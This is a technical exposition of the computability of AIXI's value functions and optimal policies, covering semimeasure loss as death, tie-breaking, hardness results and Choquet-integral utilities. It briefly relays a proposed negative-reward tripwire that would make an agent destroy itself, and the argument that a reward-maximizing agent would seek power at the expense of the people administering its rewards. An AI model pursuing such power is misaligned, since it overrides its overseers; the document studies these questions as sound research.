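$$W_\nu^\pi(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\ \lim_{m\to\infty}\ \sum_{e_t,\dots,e_m}\nu(e_t\dots e_m\mid h)\ \sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k\, r_k$$

W weights all the rewards in a percept sequence up to step m together, by the probability of the whole sequence. As m grows, every history that ends drops out of the sum, including the rewards received before it ended. Leike says that W conditions on surviving forever. This is slightly loose, because a conditional expectation would divide by the probability of survival and W does not. If the interaction continues forever with probability 1/5, W is one fifth of the reward expected on the histories that continue.

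The letters V and W follow Leike's thesis, although one proof there has V where it should have W. Leike and Hutter swap the letters in *On the Computability of AIXI*, using V for the iterative value and W for the recursive one.

### An example with two actions

Leike and Hutter show with a small environment that an agent using the iterative value may fail to maximize expected reward. At the first step the agent chooses between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever without further reward. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and ε = 0.01, the values are as follows.

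| First action | Recursive value V | Iterative value W |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5 | 0 |
| β | 0.005 | 0.005 |

For α, the sum in the definition of W is 0.5 at m = 1. No sequence of two or more percepts can follow α, so the sum is 0 from m = 2 onwards. The iterative agent therefore chooses β and gets a hundredth of the reward it would have got from α. A smaller ε can make this fraction arbitrarily small. If α instead left a probability s that the environment continued forever without further reward, W would be 0.5s for α, and the agent would choose α if s exceeded 1 percent.

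An agent that maximizes the iterative value can also abandon its plan. Suppose that step 1 gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. At step 2, a safe action gives a reward of 0.4, while a risky action ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 1. Later rewards are 0, and the discounts are the same as before. At step 1, a plan with the safe action has value 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A plan with the risky action has value 1/2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.375, because ending the interaction would also cancel the first reward.

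At step 2 the iterative value no longer includes the first reward, because it is in the past. The safe action now contributes 0.1 and the risky action 0.125, so the agent takes the risk it had planned to avoid. No policy in this environment attains the best iterative value after every history. With the recursive value, the first reward adds the same 0.5 to both plans, so the risky action is better at both steps.

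### Where the iterative value came from

Hutter's early work gave the agent a fixed lifetime. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* defines value by multiplying the probability of each sequence of percepts up to the last step m by the total reward along it, then adding up the results. An expectimax search then finds the best action by working through the steps in order, maximizing over the agent's actions and averaging over the percepts.

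Leike and Hutter describe the iterative definition as the natural adaptation of minimax search, the standard method for games such as chess, where a program assumes that its opponent will choose the reply worst for it. The program scores a line of play at its end. Similarly, the iterative definition assigns the total reward to the completed sequence, whereas the recursive definition counts each reward as it arrives.

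In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says he kept the lifetime m finite mainly because the limit as m grows might not exist. Discounting solves this problem, so the 2005 definition could let m grow without bound. Doing so is harmless if the environment never ends. According to Leike and Hutter, the definition causes problems only because semimeasures can end prematurely.

### Why a program can approximate the recursive value

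Let V*(h) be the highest recursive value that any policy attains after h. It is a quotient. The denominator is Γ_t times the probability of the percepts in h, and the numerator is the limit, as m grows, of

$$N_m=\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{k=t}^{m}\ \sum_{e_t,\dots,e_k}\gamma_k\, r_k\ \nu(e_1\dots e_k\,\|\,a_1\dots a_k)$$

Leike and Hutter's proof that V* is limit computable can be put in three steps:

1. Fix the horizon m. Only finitely many policies differ before it, and only finitely many sequences of percepts are possible. A program can replace every probability with its current lower bound and calculate the maximum. As the bounds rise, the result rises too, so N_m is lower semicomputable.
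2. Extend the horizon by one step. This adds terms for the new reward and leaves the earlier terms unchanged. No new term is negative, so N_m never falls as m grows. A program can therefore lengthen the horizon and improve the probabilities at the same time, and its results rise toward the limit of N_m. This makes the numerator lower semicomputable.
3. Divide. The denominator is lower semicomputable as well, so the quotient is limit computable, for the same reason as the conditional form of M.

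At the start of the interaction the history is empty, so if the discount is computable, the denominator is a known constant and V* is lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for sets of nonnegative rewards that include 0, and note that it does not hold in general when some rewards are negative.

The first two steps depend on rewards being nonnegative. If r_k is negative, a better lower bound on the probability of receiving it lowers the sum, and a longer horizon may lower it too. V* remains limit computable with negative rewards as long as rewards are bounded, although Leike says that his computability results require nonnegative rewards, and his proof does require them. A machine with a halting oracle could calculate the value to any precision by working out every probability up to the effective horizon, which makes the value limit computable.

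### The extra quantifier in the iterative value

For the iterative value, the quantity in the numerator is

$$f(m)=\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{e_t,\dots,e_m}\nu(e_1\dots e_m\,\|\,a_1\dots a_m)\ \sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k\, r_k$$

and it can fall as m grows. In the two-action example, f(1) is 0.5, but f(2) and all later terms are 0.005. A program can still find rising lower bounds on f(m) for each m. But these are not lower bounds on the limit, because a longer horizon may reveal that the interaction ends.

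To see which level this leads to, let W*(h) be the highest iterative value and ask whether it exceeds a rational number q. Multiplying both sides by the denominator turns this into the question whether the limit of f(m) exceeds some number q′. Apart from the borderline case where the two are equal, the answer is yes if f(m) exceeds q′ for arbitrarily large m. Let φ(m,k) be the lower bound on f(m) after k steps of computation. Since q′ contains the probability of the history, the program has only lower bounds on q′ as well, which we can write ψ(ℓ). The condition becomes

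$$\forall \ell\ \ \forall m_0\ \ \exists m\ge m_0\ \ \exists k:\quad \varphi(m,k)>\psi(\ell)$$

This has the form "for all, there exists", so W* is at level Π2. As with the measure mixture, finding upper bounds that approach the true value requires a halting oracle.

A simplified version of an environment from Leike's thesis shows that in general no program can approximate W*. The first percepts encode a number n. Every later percept carries a reward of 1, but the environment outputs each one only after the nth program in a standard list has printed another symbol. If that program prints forever, V and W are both 1. If it stops after three symbols, the agent receives three rewards, so with discounts that halve at each step, V is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875, while W is 0.

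A program that approximated W in this environment would therefore decide in the limit whether the nth program prints forever, a Π2 question that is not limit computable. V is easier to approximate because each new symbol can only add to it. Leike mixes an environment of this kind into a universal mixture, so the result also holds for some versions of AIXI.

Leike and Hutter compare W with the measure mixture, which discards silent programs just as W discards the rewards on histories that end. The parallel is exact if the reward is 1 at every step. The iterative value of a policy is then the probability, given h, that the interaction never ends.

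### Fixed lifetimes and environments that never end

If the agent's lifetime is fixed at m steps, the definition of W has no limit over growing horizons. Its numerator is f(m) for a single m, which is lower semicomputable. W* is therefore a quotient of two lower semicomputable quantities, so it is limit computable like V*, meaning that a program can approximate it. The two values are then at the same level of computability, but they can still differ. In the two-action example with a lifetime of two steps, the iterative value of α is still 0 because no history of two steps begins with α, so the agent still makes the wrong choice.

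If the environment never ends, V and W are equal, because the probabilities of all continuations of e_1…e_k up to step m add up to the probability of e_1…e_k. Summing over the later percepts in the definition of W therefore gives r_k the same weight as in V. This is why the distinction doesn't matter for AIMU.

AIMU's value is computable if the discount is, because a program can stop planning at the effective horizon. If the discount halves at each step, planning ten steps ahead keeps the error below 0.1 percent, and a program can calculate the probabilities over those ten steps to any precision.

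The same error bound holds for V in an environment that may end, but a program may then be unable to calculate the probabilities within the ten steps. The bound fails for W because an ending at step 1,000 still cancels the rewards of the first ten steps, even if the rewards after step 1,000 are negligible.

### Semimeasure loss as death

Leike and Hutter decline to discuss whether an environment can reasonably have a chance of ending. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat this chance as the agent's probability of death, which they define as the probability that no percept follows a given history and action. Without a new percept, the agent can never act again, because its policy needs one to choose the next action.

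A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can't leave. For any environment μ that may end, let μ′ be the same environment with one additional percept, which always carries a reward of 0. Whenever μ would produce nothing, μ′ produces the additional percept and repeats it forever. All other probabilities stay the same. Every policy has the same recursive value in μ and μ′, because the histories that μ′ adds contribute only zeros.

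An agent can therefore take death into account without representing it explicitly. Since μ′ never ends, V and W are equal in μ′, and both equal the recursive value in μ. But μ′ is not generally easier to compute than μ. Because μ′ is a measure, it is lower semicomputable only if it is computable, and then μ is computable too.

The equivalence also shows that the recursive value of death is 0, whatever the other rewards are. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change which policy is best if the environment can end. In an environment that never ends, it adds the same constant to the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. In the two-action example, adding 1 to every reward reverses the recursive agent's choice. Action α now gives a reward of 2 before the environment ends, which is worth 1. Action β gives a reward of 1.01 and then 1 at every later step, which is worth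 0.505 + 0.5 = 1.005.

Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the recursive value. If no reward is negative, the agent never chooses an action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

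AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from the fact that it has survived so far. Suppose the true environment carries a 10 percent risk of death at every step. AIXI's mixture also includes the normalized version of this environment, which has no such risk but otherwise makes the same predictions. Each step AIXI survives multiplies the ratio of the true environment's weight to the normalized one's by 0.9, so after 20 steps the ratio is about 12 percent of its initial value. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the true environment over the normalized one, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

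Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for the actions it takes, goes to zero even if the true risk does not. The result concerns an agent that survives for a long time, which may be very unlikely. At a risk of 10 percent per step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is less than 1 in 30,000.

AIXI doesn't necessarily come to believe that it can't die. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence against the danger by surviving a jump. It can become certain that it will live forever while still believing that a jump would kill it.

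Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, a safeguard that stops an agent before it becomes dangerous. An agent that received only negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, and its designers would not have to specify what triggers its self-destruction. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem, and that computable agents may behave differently from the ideal ones they study.

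The effect also requires an unnormalized prior. With a normalized mixture, shifting all rewards by a constant no longer changes the agent's behaviour. An explicit death state, such as the one in μ′, would allow the reward for death to be set directly.

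## Choosing an action: ties, near-optimal policies and hardness results

An agent that knows the value of every action only has to take the one with the highest value. For a program that approximates the values, this last step can be harder than everything before it. If two actions tie for the highest value, either is a good choice, but the program can't distinguish an exact tie from a difference that is still too small to detect.

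### What a tie costs

Let V*(ha) be the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. Suppose a program can calculate these values to any precision. If V*(hα) = 0.7 and V*(hβ) = 0.6, estimates with errors below 0.05 are enough to choose α. If the values differ by only 10^−30, the program needs more digits but will eventually have enough. If both are exactly 0.7, the program can't confirm that they are equal, however many digits it calculates. It could stop after a fixed number of digits and choose α, but then it would also choose α in cases where β is better by an amount too small to show in those digits.

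Some computable environments that never end have no computable optimal policy. In one of them, the first percepts are coin flips that encode a number n. The agent then chooses α or β, and no later action matters. It receives a reward of 1/2 at every later step, with at most one exception. If the nth program in a standard list prints 0 and halts after t steps, an agent that chose α receives 1 instead of 1/2 at the tth step after its choice. If the program prints 1 and halts, only an agent that chose β receives this bonus.

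Both values are computable, because running the nth program up to the effective horizon gives them to any chosen precision. If some computable policy were optimal, we could write a program that finds its own number in the list (a standard theorem allows this), works out which action the policy takes for that number, and prints 1 if the action is α and 0 if it is β. The policy takes the wrong action for this program, however it breaks ties. An optimal policy is still limit computable here, because an algorithm can recommend α at first and switch to β if the nth program prints 1 and halts.

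Leike and Hutter prove a general upper bound on this cost. If V* is Δn-computable, some optimal policy is at level Δn+1. Their proof fixes an order of preference among the actions, written ≻, to settle ties:

$$\pi(h)=a \iff \bigwedge_{a'\succ a} V^*(ha)>V^*(ha')\ \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{a\succ a'} V^*(ha)\ge V^*(ha')$$

The chosen action must be strictly better than every action above it in the tie-breaking order and at least as good as every action below it. "Strictly better" is a Σn condition, because it means that there is a rational number between the two values. "At least as good" is the negation of such a condition, so it is Πn. The conjunction of these conditions is in Δn+1.

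AIMU's value is computable, so by the theorem its optimal policy is in Δ2. The recursive value V* is in Δ2, so the optimal policies for AINU and AIXI are in Δ3. The iterative value W* is in Π2, and therefore in Δ3, so the optimal policies for W* are in Δ4.

Unlike a value, a policy has no one-sided approximations. If a program can confirm every correct statement of the form "the policy takes action a after h", it can also refute every incorrect one by waiting until it confirms a different action. Conversely, since the set of actions is finite, a program that can refute every incorrect statement can confirm the correct one by waiting until it has refuted all the other actions. The same argument works at every level, so a policy that is Σn or Πn is also Δn.

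### Near-optimal policies

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value after every history. Leike and Hutter prove that if V* is Δn-computable, then so is some ε-optimal policy, so accepting ε-optimality avoids the extra level.

A program whose guesses converge may never settle on an action if it always recommends the one with the higher current guess. For example, if both actions are worth exactly 0.5 and the guesses approach 0.5 from both sides, the recommendation may change forever. The proof therefore rounds the values to a grid of width ε/2. For ε = 0.1, the grid is 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. Each action gets a grid value less than 0.05 away from its true value, and the policy takes the action with the highest grid value. If several combinations of grid values are close enough, the policy uses the first in a fixed order. With two actions there are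 only 21 × 21 = 441 combinations to check, and ties are easy to detect because grid values are ordinary fractions.

A true value can still lie exactly 0.05 from a grid value, in which case a program may never determine whether that grid value is close enough. The program can avoid this problem by changing its recommendation only when another action's estimate exceeds the current action's by a fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly converged, each change raises the true value by at least half the margin, so the changes must stop. The final recommendation's true value is at most the margin below that of the best action.

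The proof bounds the loss from a single choice: two estimates that are each off by less than ε/2 can cost the agent less than ε. But the agent chooses again at every step, and the losses add up. With geometric discounting, a loss of at most δ at every choice amounts to at most

$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.95 this is 20δ, so the grid has to be 20 times finer. For other discount functions, the program can allow a loss of ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, ε/8 at the third and so on, which keeps the total below ε. The theorem therefore holds, but with a finer grid than the proof uses.

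Leike and Hutter point out that the tolerance ε may shrink to zero at any computable rate as the interaction goes on, without raising the policy's level. The policy's value then converges to the optimal value, and they conclude that considering only ε-optimal policies is not very restrictive. Such a policy may still take a suboptimal action at any step, because the difference in value between two actions can always be smaller than the current ε.

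### The levels of the three agents

The following table gives the upper bounds and the hardness results that Leike and Hutter prove for agents with discounting and an infinite horizon.

| Agent | Value function | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | V or W (they are equal) | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AINU | recursive, V | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI | recursive, V | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
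| AINU | iterative, W | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| AIXI | iterative, W | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |

The row for AIMU assumes a computable discount. The hardness results for AINU hold for specially designed environments, and those for AIXI hold for specially designed universal machines.

With a finite lifetime of m steps, the levels for W are the same as those for V. The policy must be a function of both m and the history. If m were fixed, the optimal policy up to step m would be a finite list of actions, which some program contains, so computability would be trivial.

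### An environment with a hidden tie

The Π2-hardness of optimal AINU comes from an environment in which detecting a tie would reveal whether a program prints forever. In a simplified version, the first percepts again encode a number n. The environment also draws a hidden number i, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Action β leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. Action α does the same if the nth program prints at least i symbols, and otherwise ends the interaction.

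If the nth program prints three symbols and then stops, α is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, while β is worth 1. If it stops after 30 symbols, α is worse by about one part in a billion. The two actions are tied only if the program prints forever, so an optimal policy that prefers α in ties takes α exactly when that happens. Whether the program prints forever is a Π2 question, which no limit computable policy can decide. An ε-optimal policy doesn't need to decide it, because it can take β every time.

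For the iterative value, the number n encodes an infinite list of programs, and i picks one of them. Action α now leads to a reward of 0 at every later step, and β leads to a reward of 1 for as long as the chosen program keeps printing. Since W excludes histories that end, β is worth more than 0 only if some program in the list prints forever, which is a Σ3 question.

Both results depend on the rule for ties. In both environments β is never worse than α, so always taking β is optimal, and a trivial program can do that. For the recursive value, giving each action its own set of tests removes this dependence, because each action is then strictly better for some n, as in the earlier example with the outputs 0 and 1.

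The environment for the recursive value doesn't transfer directly to AIXI, because AIXI's mixture contains many other environments in which small differences between α and β would break the tie. Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI with the recursive value is Σ1-hard, and therefore incomputable, and that it is at most at Δ3. These bounds are compatible with limit computability. Their summary that AIXI is not limit computable follows from their theorems for the iterative value, on a specially designed machine.

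### No version of AIXI is computable

The proof that AIXI is incomputable works for every universal machine. It adapts the argument that constructs a sequence to defeat a computable predictor, replacing the sequence with an environment that rewards the agent for departing from AIXI's policy.

Assume that an optimal policy π for the mixture ξ is computable. Let μ be the environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows π, and reward 1 at every step from its first deviation onwards. Since π is computable, so is μ, and ξ includes μ with some weight w > 0. Now let an agent follow π in μ.

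1. The agent receives only zeros. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the value of π under ξ converges to its true value in μ, which is 0. At some step it falls below w.
2. μ has predicted every percept with certainty, so its weight after updating on the history is never less than w. In μ, deviating now would bring a reward of 1 forever, which is worth 1. Under ξ, deviating is therefore worth at least w.

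At that step deviating is better than following π, so π isn't optimal for ξ. This contradicts the assumption.

For a fixed ε, the same argument excludes very few ε-optimal policies. Deviating is guaranteed to gain only about w, and an ε-optimal policy may forgo this gain if w is less than ε. With ε = 0.01 and weights of 2^−K, the argument excludes only computable policies for which μ has a description of six bits or fewer. But if ε shrinks to zero over time, it eventually falls below w. The near-optimal policies with shrinking ε are therefore limit computable but never computable, whatever the universal machine.

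### A mixture that encodes the halting problem

For a fixed ε, Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture for which every ε-optimal policy has to solve the halting problem. They start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the observations have spelled out a number n, as a row of ones followed by a zero. The next action then determines all later rewards:

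- After α, the agent receives a reward of 1/2 at every step.
- After β, it receives a reward of 1 at every step if the nth program halts. If the program never halts, the interaction ends.

ν is lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can run the nth program and assign probability to the percepts after β only once that program has halted. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac18\,\xi$$

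It is universal because it gives positive weight to ξ, and hence to every environment in ξ. Until the agent has to choose, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so the history hasn't changed their relative weights by then.

If the nth program halts, β is worth 1 in ν and α is worth 1/2, which gives β a lead of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. α may be worth more in the rest of the mixture, but by at most 1/8, because that part has weight 1/8 and values lie between 0 and 1. So β leads by at least 1/8. If the program never halts, α is worth 1/2 in ν and β is worth 0, so α leads by at least 1/8. (Bayes' rule requires dividing by the sum of the weights, 5/8, which widens the gap to at least 1/5.) A policy that takes the worse action loses at least 1/8, so an ε-optimal policy with ε = 1/9 must take the better one. For every n, its action therefore shows whether the nth program halts.

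The result extends to the iterative value W if the agent instead receives a reward of 1 after β for as long as the nth program keeps printing. W counts these rewards only if the program prints forever, so every 1/9-optimal policy must decide a Π2 question. With the iterative value and this mixture, even near-optimal versions of AIXI are not limit computable.

Leike remarks that this kind of result is stronger than plain incomputability but depends on one particular universal machine, which must give ν half of the weight. On a machine where the shortest description of ν has 200 bits, ν has a weight of about 10^−60, and an ε-optimal policy can ignore it. The construction therefore doesn't show that near-optimal AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine.

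### Planning in a known environment

These constructions don't affect ε-optimal AIMU, because a program can calculate AIMU's value to any precision. Rewards beyond the effective horizon for ε/2 can change the value by at most ε/2, so the program runs an expectimax search up to that horizon and takes the best first action.

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the program can stop after H = 104 steps, the smallest H for which 0.95^H is below 0.005. With two actions and two percepts, each step multiplies the number of histories by four, so the tree has 4^104, or about 4 × 10^62, leaves. A machine that evaluated 10^18 leaves per second would need more than 10^37 years to choose one action.

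This horizon gives the value to within ε/2, but if the agent replans at every step, the losses from cutting off the tree can accumulate to 20 times that amount. To keep the total loss below 0.01, each step must lose less than 0.0005. A horizon of 149 steps is enough, and the tree then has about 5 × 10^89 leaves.

Much of this computation comes from treating every history as different. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next percept depends only on the latest percept, called the state, and the latest action. All histories that end in the same state therefore have the same future, and a program needs only one value for each state, action and remaining number of steps. With 100 states, two actions and 104 steps, it calculates 20,800 values instead of 4 × 10^62.

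*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding an optimal policy for an MDP is P-complete, whether the horizon is finite, infinite with discounting, or infinite with average cost. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time, but it is among the hardest problems that can, so parallel computers probably can't speed it up greatly. The result applies to MDPs represented explicitly, as *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes. An environment described by 100 on/off variables has 2^100 states, so even a polynomial-time algorithm is impractical if it has to go through them all.

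### Planning with hidden states

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees observations that depend on the state but not the state itself, so it has to estimate the state from its history. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* describes this result as applying to a finite number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy efficiently step by step, even after unlimited computation in advance.

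Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can determine for every infinite-horizon POMDP whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. The theorem holds with and without discounting, but its consequences differ between the two cases.

With discounting, a POMDP with finitely many states and computable probabilities is a known environment that never ends. A program can cut off the future at the effective horizon and calculate the best value to any precision. If the best value is 0.5003 and the threshold is 0.5, the program can determine in finite time that the value is higher. It fails only if the two are exactly equal, which is the same difficulty as an exact tie between two actions. An agent that accepts an ε-optimal policy can avoid this difficulty.

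Without discounting there is no effective horizon. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal. Only goal states carry a reward, and the agent can never leave them. Nobody can bound the length of a successful plan in advance, so the agent has to maximize total undiscounted reward over an infinite horizon. Suppose the best plan found so far reaches the goal with probability 0.3 within 1,000 steps. A plan of a million steps may reach it with probability 0.9, or longer plans may do no better. Madani and colleagues show that for undiscounted objectives the approximation problems are undecidable too. The best probability of success is still lower semicomputable, because a program can try longer and longer plans and record the best result so far.

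Accepting a near-optimal policy makes the discounted problem computable but not necessarily tractable. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum. Some of the proofs assume that complexity classes such as P and NP are different, as most researchers believe.

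Restricting the policy makes some of these problems easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places finite-horizon planning with small policies in a class between NP and PSPACE. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) is about whether policies with little memory can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to one.

Leike and Hutter work with a more general class of environments than POMDPs, since it has no fixed set of hidden states and includes environments that may end. If the environment may end, cutting off the future at the effective horizon no longer guarantees a computable near-optimal policy.

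### Acting before the computation settles

A program that approximates a limit computable policy eventually settles on an action for each history, but it doesn't indicate when it has. In the mathematical model, the next percept arrives only after the agent acts, so the agent has no time limit to compute, but it still needs a rule for when to stop.

As with predictors, any computable stopping rule makes the resulting policy computable. For the mixture ξ′, no computable policy is 1/9-optimal. So under any such rule, the agent's policy falls short of the best possible value by at least 1/9 at some history.

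This can happen when the agent chooses between α and β in ν. A natural procedure outputs α while the nth program is running and switches to β if the program halts. Suppose the program halts after 10^12 steps, but the agent acts after 10^9 and takes α. It then receives 1/2 forever, although β would have given a reward of 1 at every step. Further computation would correct the output for the old history, but the agent can't return to it. Its later actions can be near-optimal only relative to what it can still achieve.

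A schedule that allows more computation would handle this program correctly, but other programs run longer. On an ordinary universal machine, where ν has negligible weight, these theorems exclude a computable rule for exact AIXI and for any version whose ε shrinks to zero, but not one that is good enough for a fixed ε.

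## Utility functions other than a sum of rewards

Standard AIXI judges a history by the discounted sum of its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace this sum with a utility function u, which assigns a number to every possible history, so percepts no longer need to contain rewards. They do this partly because an agent that maximizes an external reward signal would arguably seek power, even at the expense of the people who administer the rewards, whereas a utility function would let users choose the agent's final goal. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth adds that he doesn't expect a safe and useful utility function to be easy to write down. He also describes the paper as an early version without complete proofs.

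### Continuity and the existence of an optimal policy

A utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history and every precision, some finite beginning of the history determines the utility to that precision. Discounted reward is continuous because the rewards beyond the effective horizon add up to less than the chosen precision. Since the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the same number of steps is enough for all histories at a given precision, so every continuous utility function has an effective horizon.

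If the utility function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can collect a single undiscounted reward, worth 1 − 1/t if taken at step t. Taking the reward at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so taking it one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. The utility is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never takes the reward, because even after a million steps of waiting, the utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

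If the utility function is continuous, a compactness argument shows that an optimal policy exists. Any sequence of policies whose values approach the best possible value has a subsequence whose members agree on longer and longer histories, so the subsequence converges to a policy. By continuity, the value of this policy is the limit of the values, which is the best possible value. This last step fails in the example, where the policies "take the reward at step t" converge to "never take it" and their values converge to 1, but the value of never taking it is 0.

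Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. If the reward were 1 at every step, the utility would still be discontinuous, but taking the reward immediately would be optimal.

### Ending or ignorance

AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so for many histories, the probabilities of the possible next steps sum to less than the probability of the history itself. The difference is called the semimeasure loss. If we interpret this loss as the chance that the interaction ends, the agent needs utilities for finite histories too. Wyeth and Hutter show that a semimeasure ν then determines a unique probability distribution P over finite and infinite histories. The probability that the history ends at x equals the loss at x. Expected utility is the ordinary average of the utility function u under P.

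They require u to be continuous on this larger set, so the utilities of longer and longer beginnings of an infinite history must approach the utility of the whole history. The recursive value meets this condition because it gives a finite history the discounted rewards received so far. The iterative value fails it because it gives 0 to every finite history.

Alternatively, the loss at x can mean that some programs in the mixture have stopped making predictions, which leaves the agent ignorant of what follows x. A history can break off at a point unrelated to the agent's destruction, and a model of a destroyed machine could still produce blank percepts forever. On this reading, the agent's belief is the set of all probability distributions over infinite histories that give each event at least the probability ν gives it. Each distribution divides the loss at x among the continuations of x in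 its own way. Such a set is called a credal set, a term that *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces to Levi.

An agent with a credal set has many expected utilities for each policy, so it needs a rule for comparing policies. It could normalize, which selects one distribution from the set. Wyeth and Hutter instead study an agent that maximizes its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.

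### The Choquet integral

The worst-case expected utility can be calculated without searching the set. For a nonnegative utility it equals the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s:

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

The formula integrates, over all levels b, the probability that the utility is at least b. With an ordinary probability distribution, this gives the expected value. With a semimeasure, the loss at x counts towards "utility at least b" only if every infinite continuation of x has utility at least b.

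The earlier semimeasure gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/4 each as the first symbol and loses the other half before the first symbol. In this example, the utility is 1 if the sequence starts with 0 and 3 if it starts with 1. Every sequence has a utility of at least 1, so ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 1. For b between 1 and 3, only sequences that start with 1 have a utility of at least b. The lost half doesn't count because it might have gone to a 0, so ν(u ≥ b) is 1/4. The integral is therefore 1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5.

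Giving the lost half of the probability to sequences that start with 0 produces the same result, 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. Normalizing would give 2, and treating the loss as an ending with utility 0 would give 1.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that the Choquet integral equals the expected utility under P if each finite history gets the utility of its worst infinite continuation. An ignorant, pessimistic agent therefore acts like one that thinks the interaction may end and considers an ending as bad as the worst continuation.

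This makes the recursive value a special case. Suppose the possible rewards form a finite set of nonnegative numbers that includes 0, and the utility is the discounted sum of rewards. The worst continuation of any history is then an endless run of zeros, so its utility is the discounted sum of the rewards received so far.

### The perilous environment

The environment described earlier with a safe and a risky action, which Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, shows what happens when 0 is not a possible reward. The safe action pays 1, while the risky one ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise pays 2. The discount at step t is 2^−t. An agent that always takes the risky action receives its reward at step t with probability 2^−t, so its recursive value is 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3, compared with 1 for always taking the safe action.

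Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy's Choquet integral is higher than 2/3, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation of any history is a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy guarantees at least 1 per step, which is worth 1 in total, and it gets an extra 1 at step t with probability 2^−t, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Its Choquet integral is 4/3, and the safe policy's is still 1, so the ranking reverses. If the designers added 0 to the list of possible rewards, the risky policy's value would fall back to 2/3, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

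An advantage of the Choquet integral is that adding a constant to u adds the same constant to every policy's value. Shifting all rewards therefore doesn't change the agent's initial ranking of policies, provided the list of possible rewards shifts with them. Under the death reading, a shift can change the ranking, as Martin and colleagues showed.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that reading the loss as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism, and they mention a philosophically justified normalization as an alternative. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* cites a derivation of the worst-case rule from natural axioms on preferences, which gives anyone who accepts the axioms a reason to follow the rule.

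### Which expected utilities a program can approximate

Wyeth and Hutter's main computability theorem concerns the Choquet integral. It assumes that u is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable on infinite histories, and that the environment is lower semicomputable. The best value that any policy attains is then lower semicomputable. The value of a particular policy is too, if the policy and the environment together produce a lower semicomputable semimeasure. The proof has three parts:

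1. A program can find rising lower bounds on the worst utility that can follow a finite history x. To confirm that this utility exceeds q, it has to check infinitely many continuations, but it can confirm each one after reading finitely many symbols. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, finitely many beginnings cover all the continuations, so the check eventually finishes.
2. As a history grows, fewer continuations remain possible, so the worst utility can only rise or stay the same. When the program discovers that an environment produces another percept after x, it moves probability from x to a longer history, and this can't lower the value.
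3. The program evaluates more and more policies in parallel and keeps the highest lower bound found so far.

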